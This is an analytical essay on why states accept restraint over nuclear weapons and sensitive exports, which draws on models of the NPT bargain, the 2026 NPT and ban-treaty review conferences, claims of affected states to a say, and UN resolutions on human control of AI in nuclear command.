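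Countries can also seek influence in other ways. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists specialising in one part of the supply chain as one of four approaches, along with aligning with a superpower, sharing capabilities with other countries and hedging between suppliers. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India without assuming that a central position automatically produces leverage. She finds that such states can also gain influence by delaying commitments, aligning selectively and mediating between rival sets of rules.

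Supplier states may do better by asking for something in return for their cooperation than by threatening to withhold parts. In 2023, the United States wanted Dutch export controls and preferred an agreement to using its own rules. An ally in that position could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models before it agrees to restrict its sales. It could not ask for very much, because Washington might impose the restrictions itself, as the MATCH Act would require. But the ally would be asking for compensation for a loss it was about to accept anyway, and it would not have to convince anyone that it was willing to ruin its most valuable company.

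## Why states without the capability accept restraint

A government that promises not to build a weapon, or not to sell a machine, gives something up. It has reason to agree only if it gets back at least as much. Economists call this a participation condition. For a state deciding whether to join the NPT, it looks like this:

shared benefits + rivals' restraint + penalties avoided ≥ value of what the state gives up

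A state that agrees not to build nuclear weapons can share in benefits such as reactor technology and, for some states, an ally's protection. It also gains if its rivals show the same restraint and its neighbours do not build nuclear weapons either. It avoids the sanctions, lost trade or attacks it might suffer by refusing. In return, it gives up the option of a nuclear arsenal but saves the cost of building one.

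That option is worth very little to most countries. The condition matters mainly for the 30 or more states that have explored building nuclear weapons, most of which have none today.

### Verdier's contract

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) treats the NPT as a contract that the nuclear-armed states offer to all other states. In its model, neighbouring rivals are paired, and each state decides whether to build nuclear weapons at cost c. A state that builds alone gains influence worth z, and its neighbour loses the same amount.

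| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| State builds | −c | z − c |
| State abstains | −z | 0 |

If the influence a state gains from a weapons programme, z, is worth more than the programme costs, c, each state does better by building, whether or not its rival builds, although both would prefer that neither did. States that already have the capability can offer a reward, a, to those that accept restraint and impose a sanction, d, on those that refuse. A state accepts if a + d is at least z − c. For example, if influence is worth 8 and a programme costs 3, the reward and sanction must total at least 5, which could be a reward of 3 and a threatened sanction of 2.

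A state might also join, take the reward and cheat. If q is the chance that cheating goes unnoticed and s is the punishment for getting caught, the state complies only if the reward a plus s is at least (z − c) / (1 − q). In the same example, the reward and punishment must add up to 5.6 if inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats, and to 10 if they catch half.

In this model, building is always worth z − c more than abstaining, so the rival's choice does not appear in either condition. Real governments seem to care more about what their rivals do. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that his country could build nuclear weapons quickly and easily, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. Kaplow (2014) argues that when a state's payoff depends heavily on what others do, the treaty's track record influences the state's compliance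 more. News of violations then makes further violations more likely.

Verdier's main result is that possessors can win agreement most efficiently by combining a treaty with separate deals. A treaty gives everyone the same terms, so it has to satisfy the most reluctant state that the possessors hope to attract, and it gives all the others more than they need. Separate deals give each state only what it needs, but somebody has to negotiate every one of them. The treaty alone was enough for countries such as Bolivia and Senegal, which were at peace with their neighbours. States with more to give up, such as South Korea, also received a superpower's promise of protection. The possessors threatened the most reluctant states, such as India and Pakistan, with sanctions rather than offering concessions to win their agreement.

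He tested the model against data on how quickly up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. Countries with a long-running military rival ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than similar countries without one. A formal promise of defence from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71 percent. Between 1977 and 1991, when the main supplier states disagreed over exports, the rate was half what it was before and after. The number of countries that had already joined made no noticeable difference, which counts against peer pressure as an explanation.

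The finding about guarantees depends on separate treatment of the members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. They ratified more slowly than others despite their American guarantee. Verdier has no ready explanation. Perhaps the region's own 1967 treaty gave them another way to renounce nuclear weapons. States willing to rely on a superpower may also have been more inclined to sign whatever treaty it favoured, in which case the guarantee itself had less effect than the figure suggests.

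### Coe and Vaynman on superpower collusion

Verdier treats the nuclear-armed states as a single actor. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) ask why the two superpowers would act together when they were enemies. Well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting some of its allies have nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired them and became much harder for their superpower allies to manage.

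In a set of reviews by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Coe explains why the superpowers changed course and opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. If the United States let its allies build them, the Soviet Union would let its own allies do the same. Neither superpower would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over their allies, so they would do better to stop any other state from building the weapons. But neither could do this alone, because a state under pressure from one superpower could turn to the other for help.

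Coe and Vaynman argue that coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers could use it only if most states complied willingly. In their account, most states did so because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, which they could expect only if someone stopped the few governments determined to build a bomb.

The two theories disagree about the states that are hardest to persuade. In Verdier's, the possessors exclude and punish these states, and the treaty continues without them. In Coe and Vaynman's, the superpowers have to force them to comply, because each new nuclear state weakens its neighbours' reasons for restraint. India and Pakistan fit Verdier's theory better, since both stayed out of the treaty and built weapons. Taiwan, which gave up its programme under American pressure, is closer to Coe and Vaynman's.

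Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT, and found support for their predictions. The superpowers pressed reluctant governments to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and did not support states that wanted the bomb. According to Coe, the United States opposed proliferation to every state after the mid-1960s, including some that had never pursued nuclear weapons but might have been interested in them.

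The historian Leopoldo Nuti is not persuaded, and argues in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other and because Moscow feared a West German bomb. He also thinks both relaxed their opposition when other interests mattered more. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might balance China. Another reviewer quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying of American objections to Pakistan's programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being". The United States then gave Pakistan full military aid until 1990. A government can oppose a nuclear programme on the record and still arm the country running it, so data on opposition may exaggerate how hard the superpowers tried to stop these programmes.

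It is also unclear whether the regime needs two cooperating superpowers. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the Cold War gave hold-outs ways to evade pressure, and that non-proliferation became much stronger once the United States had no equal. Verdier's data fit this argument, since countries ratified more than twice as fast after 1990. Coe and Vaynman might reply that Russia was still cooperating in the 1990s. Both sides would expect trouble if several great powers protected the states that the others were pressuring.

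### Ten states and a limited budget

A simple example with invented numbers shows how willing states make it feasible to coerce the rest. Ten states value their own weapons programmes at 1 to 10 units respectively. Restraint by all is worth 2 units to each of them. The possessors can also share civilian technology, which gives each recipient 4 units and takes 1 from the possessors. The possessors lose 3 units for each unwilling state they force to comply, and they share nothing with those states.

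Without sharing, only the states that value their programmes at 1 and 2 units join willingly. The possessors have to coerce the other eight, which takes 24 units. With sharing, joining is worth 6 units, so six states join willingly. Sharing takes 6 units and coercing the remaining four states takes 12, for a total of 18. If the possessors have 20 units, they can get all ten states to join only by sharing.

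The last two rows of the table add Verdier's security guarantees, assuming each is worth 2 units to the recipient and means a loss of 1 unit for the possessors.

| Offer | States that join willingly | Cost of benefits | Cost of coercion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint only | 2 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Restraint and technology | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| The same, with guarantees for states 7 and 8 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
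| The same, with guarantees for all eight | 8 | 16 | 6 | 22 |

Guarantees save money if the possessors offer them only to the two states that would not join without them. Offering them to all eight exceeds the budget, because the possessors would also pay for guarantees to six states that would have joined anyway.

Small changes can also make the technology-sharing arrangement unaffordable. If states stopped believing in their rivals' restraint and valued it at nothing, only four would join for the technology, and the total cost would rise from 18 to 22. It would also rise to 22 if a rival great power protected the unwilling states and raised the cost of coercing each from 3 to 4.

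### When the sacrifice is lost sales

A supplier state that agrees to restrict exports gives up income. Suppose its firms would lose 30 million euros a year in profit. The government thinks that keeping the technology from the buyer is worth 10 million to its own security, and it expects to avoid 5 million in penalties from a powerful ally by agreeing. It then needs another 15 million to be no worse off. If a competing supplier takes the order instead, the security benefit disappears and the government needs 25 million, which is why suppliers care so much about being undercut.

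Compensation could take the form of replacement orders, a share of research costs or, for a supplier to the AI industry, guaranteed access to frontier models. Lost sales are easier to price than a forgone weapon because firms have order books, although firms also have a reason to exaggerate their losses. The government signs the agreement but a company bears most of the loss, so some of the compensation has to reach that company. Compensation also has to last, because the supplier loses money every year the restriction is in force, and the losses continue after it ends if the buyer has built its own industry by then.

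The Carnegie Endowment (2017) published a similar proposal for nuclear technology, in which the United States would "buy out" allies' sensitive nuclear programmes with political, economic and military assistance. In return, an ally would forgo its NPT right to develop the full nuclear fuel cycle. According to the proposal, such offers are likely to work only at the earliest stage, before a country has built the capability. If the same is true of exports, compensating a supplier is cheapest before it has factories and customers, a stage the Dutch lithography industry passed long ago.

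Some suppliers accept losses without compensation. After India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a Canadian reactor, the Canadian government refused nuclear deals with any country that had not ratified the NPT. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, shows that Canada made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. He concludes that Canada's threat caused South Korea to ratify in 1975, though many scholars credit the United States. American officials found it harder to be so blunt because Washington had many other interests in its alliances. In both formal theories, the superpowers do the persuading, and neither theory explains why a country with no nuclear weapons would do so at its own expense.

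### Did the NPT reduce proliferation?

Governments in the 1960s expected many more nuclear-armed states than the nine that exist today. Lee and Nacht consider the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) largely effective, while its critics see only a limited correlation between the treaty and non-proliferation. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the non-proliferation regime reduced proliferation substantially, an effect earlier studies had not found.

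Comparing members with non-members can hardly settle the matter, because the states most willing to give up nuclear weapons are also the most willing to join. Suppose that in the toy example the treaty has no effect and only the two keenest states would ever build a bomb. None of the six willing members builds one, but two of the four states outside do. The treaty appears to cut the rate of proliferation from 50 percent to zero, even though it changed no government's decision.

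Comparing members with non-members can also make the regime look weaker than it is. Pressure brings reluctant states into the treaty, and some of them then cheat, as Iraq, Libya and North Korea did. Export controls and the threat of sanctions also restrain states outside the treaty, so their behaviour does not show what would happen without the regime.

Records of what officials thought at the time avoid some of these problems. O'Mahoney found that after India's test, military hardliners and sceptics in Italy and Japan argued for developing nuclear weapons or keeping the option open, which was a reason to delay ratification, perhaps indefinitely. They evidently expected the treaty to hinder them. Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, also argued in 1974 that ratification would make it harder domestically to decide to build the bomb. This is good evidence that the treaty mattered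 in countries that were close to a decision, but it comes from only a few of them.

The evidence that shared technology persuades states to join the NPT is weak. O'Mahoney cites a statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that, on average, members were no more likely than other states to receive peaceful nuclear technology, and perhaps less likely to sign a cooperation agreement. If states outside the treaty can get the same reactors, access to technology gives them no reason to join. In O'Mahoney's cases, suppliers did threaten to withhold technology, but these cases all come from the two years after India's test, when Canada and the United States were paying unusual attention.

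Researchers also disagree about penalties. *Stopping the Bomb*, Nicholas Miller's book discussed in the 2019 reviews, finds that American sanctions work when the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States. Their effect is easy to miss, because a government that expects sanctions may never start a programme. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) uses data from 1945 to 2012 and finds that lasting peacetime commitments are the most effective way to get states to reverse their programmes, while coercion often increases the risk of proliferation. Both could be right, because a threat may deter a government that has not yet invested much, whereas sanctions on one that already has a programme may convince it that it needs the bomb.

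The evidence makes it likely that the treaty, guarantees, export controls and threats together prevented some states from building nuclear weapons. How much the treaty contributed by itself is much less certain.

### The complaint of an unequal exchange

States without nuclear weapons complain that they have kept their side of the bargain and the possessors have not. *A Broken Bargain*, from the British nuclear policy think tank BASIC, sets out the case. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Every nuclear-armed state is modernising its forces, and several are enlarging them. The possessors still demand restraint from Iran and from states such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia that might want a nuclear option.

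The possessors respond by blaming one another. American officials say a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense while China builds up its arsenal, and that they have proposed talks among all five. China says the countries with the largest arsenals should go first, and calls the American proposal an attempt to shift responsibility. Russia says it offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. These may be fair answers to another possessor, but they are not much use to a country that gave up nuclear weapons decades ago and sees no reductions.

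Verdier leaves disarmament out of his model, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept their promise to disarm. States kept joining the treaty anyway, which suggests that most of them valued their neighbours' restraint more than that promise. But a government can stay in the treaty and still refuse new obligations, such as stricter inspections.

Many of these states also want negative security assurances, which are promises by possessors not to use nuclear weapons against them. These are a smaller commitment than a security guarantee like South Korea's, which obliges the protector to fight for its ally, and possessors could give them to every NPT member that keeps its obligations. But they are hard to make believable. Most existing assurances are political declarations with exceptions, and Russia's 2024 doctrine allows for nuclear use against a non-nuclear state that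 has a nuclear-armed backer. Ukraine has particular reason to be sceptical. When it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties took these arguments to New York for the NPT Review Conference, which ran from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated an early draft and revised it repeatedly. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the revisions removed references to no first use and to a successor to New START, and weakened the language on legally binding negative security assurances. They also removed a passage on maintaining human control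 over nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals or rely on them less. They can evidently still collude to avoid taking on obligations. But a large majority of states defeated an American attempt to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

The immediate cause of failure was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping it, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks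 even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five possessors' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

The parties lost less than the lack of a final document might suggest. Elbahtimy writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that they came remarkably close to agreement, and their legal obligations remain the same. The draft was also modest. Its most useful provision might have been a structured discussion, at the next conference in 2031, of the nuclear-weapon states' reports on their own forces. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa said afterwards that many non-nuclear states had been flexible and that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states.

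### The attacks on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. Iran belonged to the NPT, and the attackers struck nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. But the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Britain says Iran has failed to cooperate fully with inspectors for more than two decades.

Other governments could draw opposite conclusions from the bombing of Iran. One that is tempted to cheat now has more reason to fear the penalty, but one that wants a large civilian programme, and perhaps the option of a weapon later, may conclude that inspections offer no protection and reveal targets to an attacker. It may also notice that North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty and tested a bomb, has not been attacked in the same way. The effect on confidence therefore depends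 on whether other governments think Iran was attacked for breaking the rules or despite accepting them. At the Review Conference, many states wanted the final document to express concern about Iran's non-compliance, while others stressed that two nuclear-armed countries had bombed a state without nuclear weapons.

The attacks may have done more damage to cooperation among the great powers, though they are at most one cause of its decline, most of which came before June 2025. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, notes that Russia was a leading partner in the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018. Russia now relies on Iranian and North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, China buys large amounts of Iranian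 oil, and both Russia and China block international pressure on Iran and North Korea. On Coe and Vaynman's theory, this is a serious problem because a state with a great-power protector is much harder to coerce.

The one close precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, which belonged to the NPT. The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn the attack, and the treaty kept gaining members. This time the United States took part in the attack, so governments have less reason to see it as one outsider's breach of the rules. Iraq's response is also a reason not to judge confidence in the treaty by how many states leave. Iraq stayed in but started a secret weapons programme that employed 7,000 people and escaped Western inspectors for nearly a decade.

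## Whether states that would be harmed should have a say

A state that could build nuclear weapons, or that makes a part other countries need, can ask for something in return for restraint. Most states can do neither. If they have a claim to influence the rules on a dangerous capability, it comes from what that capability could do to them. The argument runs as follows:

1. People whom a decision would seriously affect have a claim to influence it.
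2. The use of some capabilities would seriously harm people in distant states.
3. The rules on a capability change how likely its use is, or how much harm it would do.
4. The governments of those states therefore have a claim to influence the rules.

A say over rules is worth very little if the rules do not change how a technology is used. The argument for giving a say to states that would be harmed also assumes that their governments represent the people at risk, which is doubtful where those people cannot vote the government out.

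### Goodin and the all-affected principle

Philosophers call the first premise the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is a well-known defence of it. It starts from the problem that a group cannot settle by vote who belongs to it, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. In practice, countries rely on borders and history. Goodin argues that living in the same territory matters mainly because neighbours usually affect one another's interests, which would make borders only a rough guide to who should have a vote.

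The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance whom a decision will affect. Suppose a government is choosing between two sites for a nuclear test, one near its eastern neighbour and one near its western neighbour. Only one neighbour will get the fallout, but which one depends on the decision, and the decision may depend on who takes part in it. Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone whom any available option might affect, and he accepts that for large decisions this means nearly everyone in the world. He suggests that where a worldwide vote is impractical, states might instead limit what they do to outsiders or compensate them.

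Compensation can work for states harmed by a nuclear test. After a nuclear war, there might be no court to award compensation and no functioning government to pay it, so limits agreed in advance are the only realistic substitute for giving harmed states a say.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to the principle that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer will greatly affect all of them, but none has a claim to vote on it. A nuclear-armed government might see its own defence the same way. However, a rejected suitor loses nothing he was entitled to, while fallout could kill people in other countries. The principle is more plausible if it covers only harms that people have a right to be protected from.

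The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which only people bound by a decision have a claim to a say in it. Its defenders reason that laws are commands backed by the threat of punishment, so the people who must obey them should help make them. On this view, people who are affected by a decision but not bound by it may have a right to protection from harm, but not to a vote.

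The rival principle, that people who must obey a law should have a say in it, usually gives fewer people a vote. But American export law binds a Dutch company that assembles machines in the Netherlands, so even this principle seems to give the Dutch a claim to influence that law. *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (Goodin, 2016) makes the general point that states apply many of their laws abroad, so the principle gives many people outside their borders a say.

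### Fallout, famine and refused exports

States in the path of fallout from another country's nuclear tests have the simplest claim to a say. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, which were spreading radioactive dust across the region. The court told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on their territory while it considered the case. France tested anyway that summer and the next. It then announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court closed the case in December 1974.

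The two governments wanted the fallout to stop and never asked for a vote on French defence policy. The all-subjected principle can accommodate their demand as a right not to be harmed. A court can consider a test that has happened or is about to happen, but a nuclear war might be over within hours, so a right that a state can enforce only afterwards offers it little protection.

A distant country that imports its food could suffer more from a nuclear war than countries closer to the explosions. Burning cities might send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail. Countries with surplus grain would probably keep it. The climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after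 one between the United States and Russia.

Scientists dispute how much soot would rise that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a regional war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the climate much. The importer's claim therefore depends on contested science, but it can stand even if the higher estimates are uncertain, because a 10 percent chance of losing a third of the population is a serious harm.

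States that cannot buy a useful technology because of export controls are harmed by the controls rather than by the technology. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries while exempting about 18 close partners. Poland and Switzerland were among the countries that would have faced a cap. The government dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

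Nozick's objection has more force here, because Poland had no prior right to buy Nvidia's chips. By contrast, an NPT member that keeps its obligations can say that Article IV promised it access to nuclear technology. Giving the buyer a vote on its own case would also defeat the purpose of an export control, because every state secretly trying to build a weapon would vote to receive the parts. A fairer arrangement would give the buyer reasons for a refusal and a chance to answer them.

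| State | Claim if being affected is enough | Claim if only those bound count | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour in the path of fallout | Strong | None to a vote, but a right not to be harmed | Warning, consultation and limits on use |
| Distant food importer | Strong if the cooling is likely | The same | A part in making rules that reduce the risk of war |
| State denied a technology | Weaker, unless others promised it access | Only where conditions of sale bind it | Reasons for the refusal and a chance to reply |

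The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, gives the better answer for nuclear war. It would be strange if the people of a country facing famine from such a war had less standing than a firm that has to file export paperwork.

### A harm that reaches everyone does not reach everyone equally

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This answers part of the worry about Goodin's conclusion, because everyone can have some claim without all having the same one.

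An example with invented numbers shows how stakes can differ between countries. Suppose a war between two nuclear-armed states has a 50 percent chance of causing heavy fallout in a neighbouring country, which would kill 10 percent of its people. The war also has a 20 percent chance of causing severe cooling, which would kill 40 percent of the people in a distant food importer and 2 percent in a grain exporter.

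| State | Chance of harm if war occurs | Share of people who would die | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Food importer | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Grain exporter | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

Although the same cooling affects the importer and the exporter, the importer has 20 times as much at stake. The importer also has more at stake than the neighbour when measured by the share of the population expected to die, but that ranking can reverse when measured by the number of people. If the neighbour has 50 million inhabitants and the importer has 5 million, the neighbour's expected deaths are 2.5 million (5%) and the importer's are 400,000 (8%).

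Using such figures to set voting weights would lead to prolonged argument over the estimates, but they are good enough for rough distinctions, such as consulting food importers separately from countries that could feed themselves.

People in the possessor states are among the most exposed, since their cities would be targets. The all-affected principle therefore supports adding other voices while keeping theirs. Affected states also disagree about what they want. Many American allies think nuclear weapons make war less likely, and a government that believes this may use its say to defend the weapons.

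### Information, consultation, votes and vetoes

A claim to influence a decision could mean several things, and existing agreements already grant some of them.

| Form of say | What the affected state can do | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Prepare for the harm | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents |
| Consultation | Object before the decision, and get an answer | The 1991 Espoo Convention on projects that could harm neighbours |
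| Vote | Help to form a majority | Resolutions of the UN General Assembly |
| Veto | Block a decision alone | Conferences that decide by consensus |

Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union did not disclose at first. The convention requires members to report a serious release from a civilian reactor, but lets them choose whether to report an accident with a nuclear weapon. The Espoo Convention requires members to consult their neighbours before building a nuclear power station. Affected states therefore have firmer rights over a neighbour's civilian reactors than over nuclear weapons stationed there.

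Giving information to the states that would be harmed is easier to justify than giving them any other kind of say, because the government that holds the capability still makes the decision. The need for secrecy limits what that government can share, since publishing the locations of its launchers would make them easier to destroy. It could still explain in general terms how it keeps people in charge of them.

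A veto lets a state block new rules but not create them. It is therefore valuable to a state that wants to keep the existing situation, but almost useless to one that wants a new rule to protect it.

### The ban treaty and its first review conference

The usual objection to giving affected states a say is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if no possessor joins, the members have made rules only for themselves. This objection applies most strongly to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since January 2021, because none of the nine nuclear-armed states belongs to it.

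Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not help anyone else do so or let another state station such weapons on their territory. These rules could indirectly constrain states that have nuclear weapons. If the Netherlands joined, for instance, the American bombs at its air base would have to be removed, but no member of NATO has joined.

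The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026). The 75 parties attended with 26 states that have signed but not ratified and 46 observers, together nearly 150 of the UN's 193 members. Membership is growing slowly, up from 74 parties in October 2025.

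Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the ban treaty's review conference agreed on a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's attack on "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The parties also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. A passage on human control was dropped from the draft at the NPT conference in May. The ban treaty's parties could adopt theirs because no nuclear-armed state was there to object, but for the same reason it commits no nuclear-armed state to anything.

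The parties' most concrete decision was to create a UN-managed programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. It will match affected communities with offers of help from governments and other organisations. This is close to the compensation Goodin suggested, except that the states responsible for the tests do not have to pay. The parties postponed creating a trust fund.

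Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had also influenced states that have nuclear weapons. She pointed out that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and that France had expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference. The timing is weak evidence that the conference caused these steps, since veterans and Polynesian groups had campaigned for such measures for years. Neither step affects the weapons Britain and France have now.

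More than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly expects the total to grow, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). The ban treaty has not reduced any arsenal. It compares less poorly with the NPT than one might expect, though, because the NPT's nuclear-weapon states used their presence at the May conference to remove specific commitments. Including nuclear-armed states in negotiations makes a binding promise possible, but evidently is not enough to produce one.

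### The landmine convention and the withdrawals since 2025

Supporters of the ban treaty often point to the 1997 convention against anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. They make decisions by consensus. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban separately, and they signed one 14 months later. More than 160 states eventually joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

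Some states outside the Mine Ban Treaty still changed their behaviour. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. China told campaigners that it had fewer than five million mines in stock, compared with an earlier estimate of 110 million. Recorded legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. Campaigners counted about 25 casualties a day in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013.

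Not all of this was due to the convention. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the signing, and clearing old minefields would have saved lives without any ban. Many of the convention's members also possessed mines, and together they destroyed more than 55 million, so it is a poor example of a rule made entirely by states without the weapon. It does show that a treaty can work without the largest possessors if enough of the others join.

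The restraint was also fragile. The United States dropped its limits in 2020, restored them in 2022 and agreed in 2024 to supply mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 and left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which had laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. Ukraine, also a member, declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention has no provision for that.

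The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that in December 2025 states still voted 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions, to promote the convention. Russia cast the only vote against. Only five members have left, but they were the ones most likely to have to fight a land war. Their governments decided that following a rule their most dangerous neighbour ignored was no longer worth the military disadvantage.

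The nuclear ban treaty is less vulnerable to withdrawals than the landmine convention because its members give up less by staying. A country that leaves the landmine convention can have mines within months. Ireland or Samoa would gain no nuclear weapon by leaving the ban treaty, so membership is easy to keep, but it also does little to reduce the danger.

### Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command

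Affected states can also work in bodies that include the states with the dangerous capabilities. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The resolution passed without a vote in favour from any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems continue until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and confirming that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invites them to tell other states, voluntarily, how they carry out these policies. Among the forms of say described above, this is a request for information, with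 an exception for national security.

The resolution is not legally binding. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani, writing for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarise the explanations. Russia said it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, control and communications, and China gave a similar reason. Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they disclose.

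These votes seem odd because several of the same governments had already accepted much of the resolution's substance. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that people should keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain and France have a policy of keeping people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. The resolution refers to both statements.

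However, the American and Chinese statement covers only the decision to launch, while the resolution covers all of NC3, including early warning. A government that let software sort radar signals but left the launch decision to its president would keep the 2024 promise, though it might have to explain to other states what "oversight" of the software meant. The complaint about benefits also has some basis, since the resolution mentions AI's usefulness for verifying disarmament but not for preventing false warnings.

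Russia's argument is weaker because, if the possessors must agree before anyone else discusses the matter, a single possessor can delay the discussion indefinitely. Affected states would then have no say before the systems are built, when it might matter most.

Mennesson and Harjani think the opposition suggests that even non-binding resolutions can create expectations that possessors want to avoid. This is plausible, but governments also vote against texts they consider badly written. A nuclear-armed state publishing the kind of policy the resolution calls for would be better evidence.

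The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, and the ban treaty's parties repeated the demand for human control that December.

A broader resolution on military AI won much more support on the same day in 2025, passing by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. It set up informal discussions in Geneva and did not demand any particular policy. France and Britain did not vote against it, but the United States did, although it had supported a similar text in 2024. The American delegation feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

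### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea tried a less formal approach by starting the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The summits produce voluntary principles and practical advice instead of treaties. The 2026 document calls for compliance with the law, continued human involvement and help for countries with less expertise.

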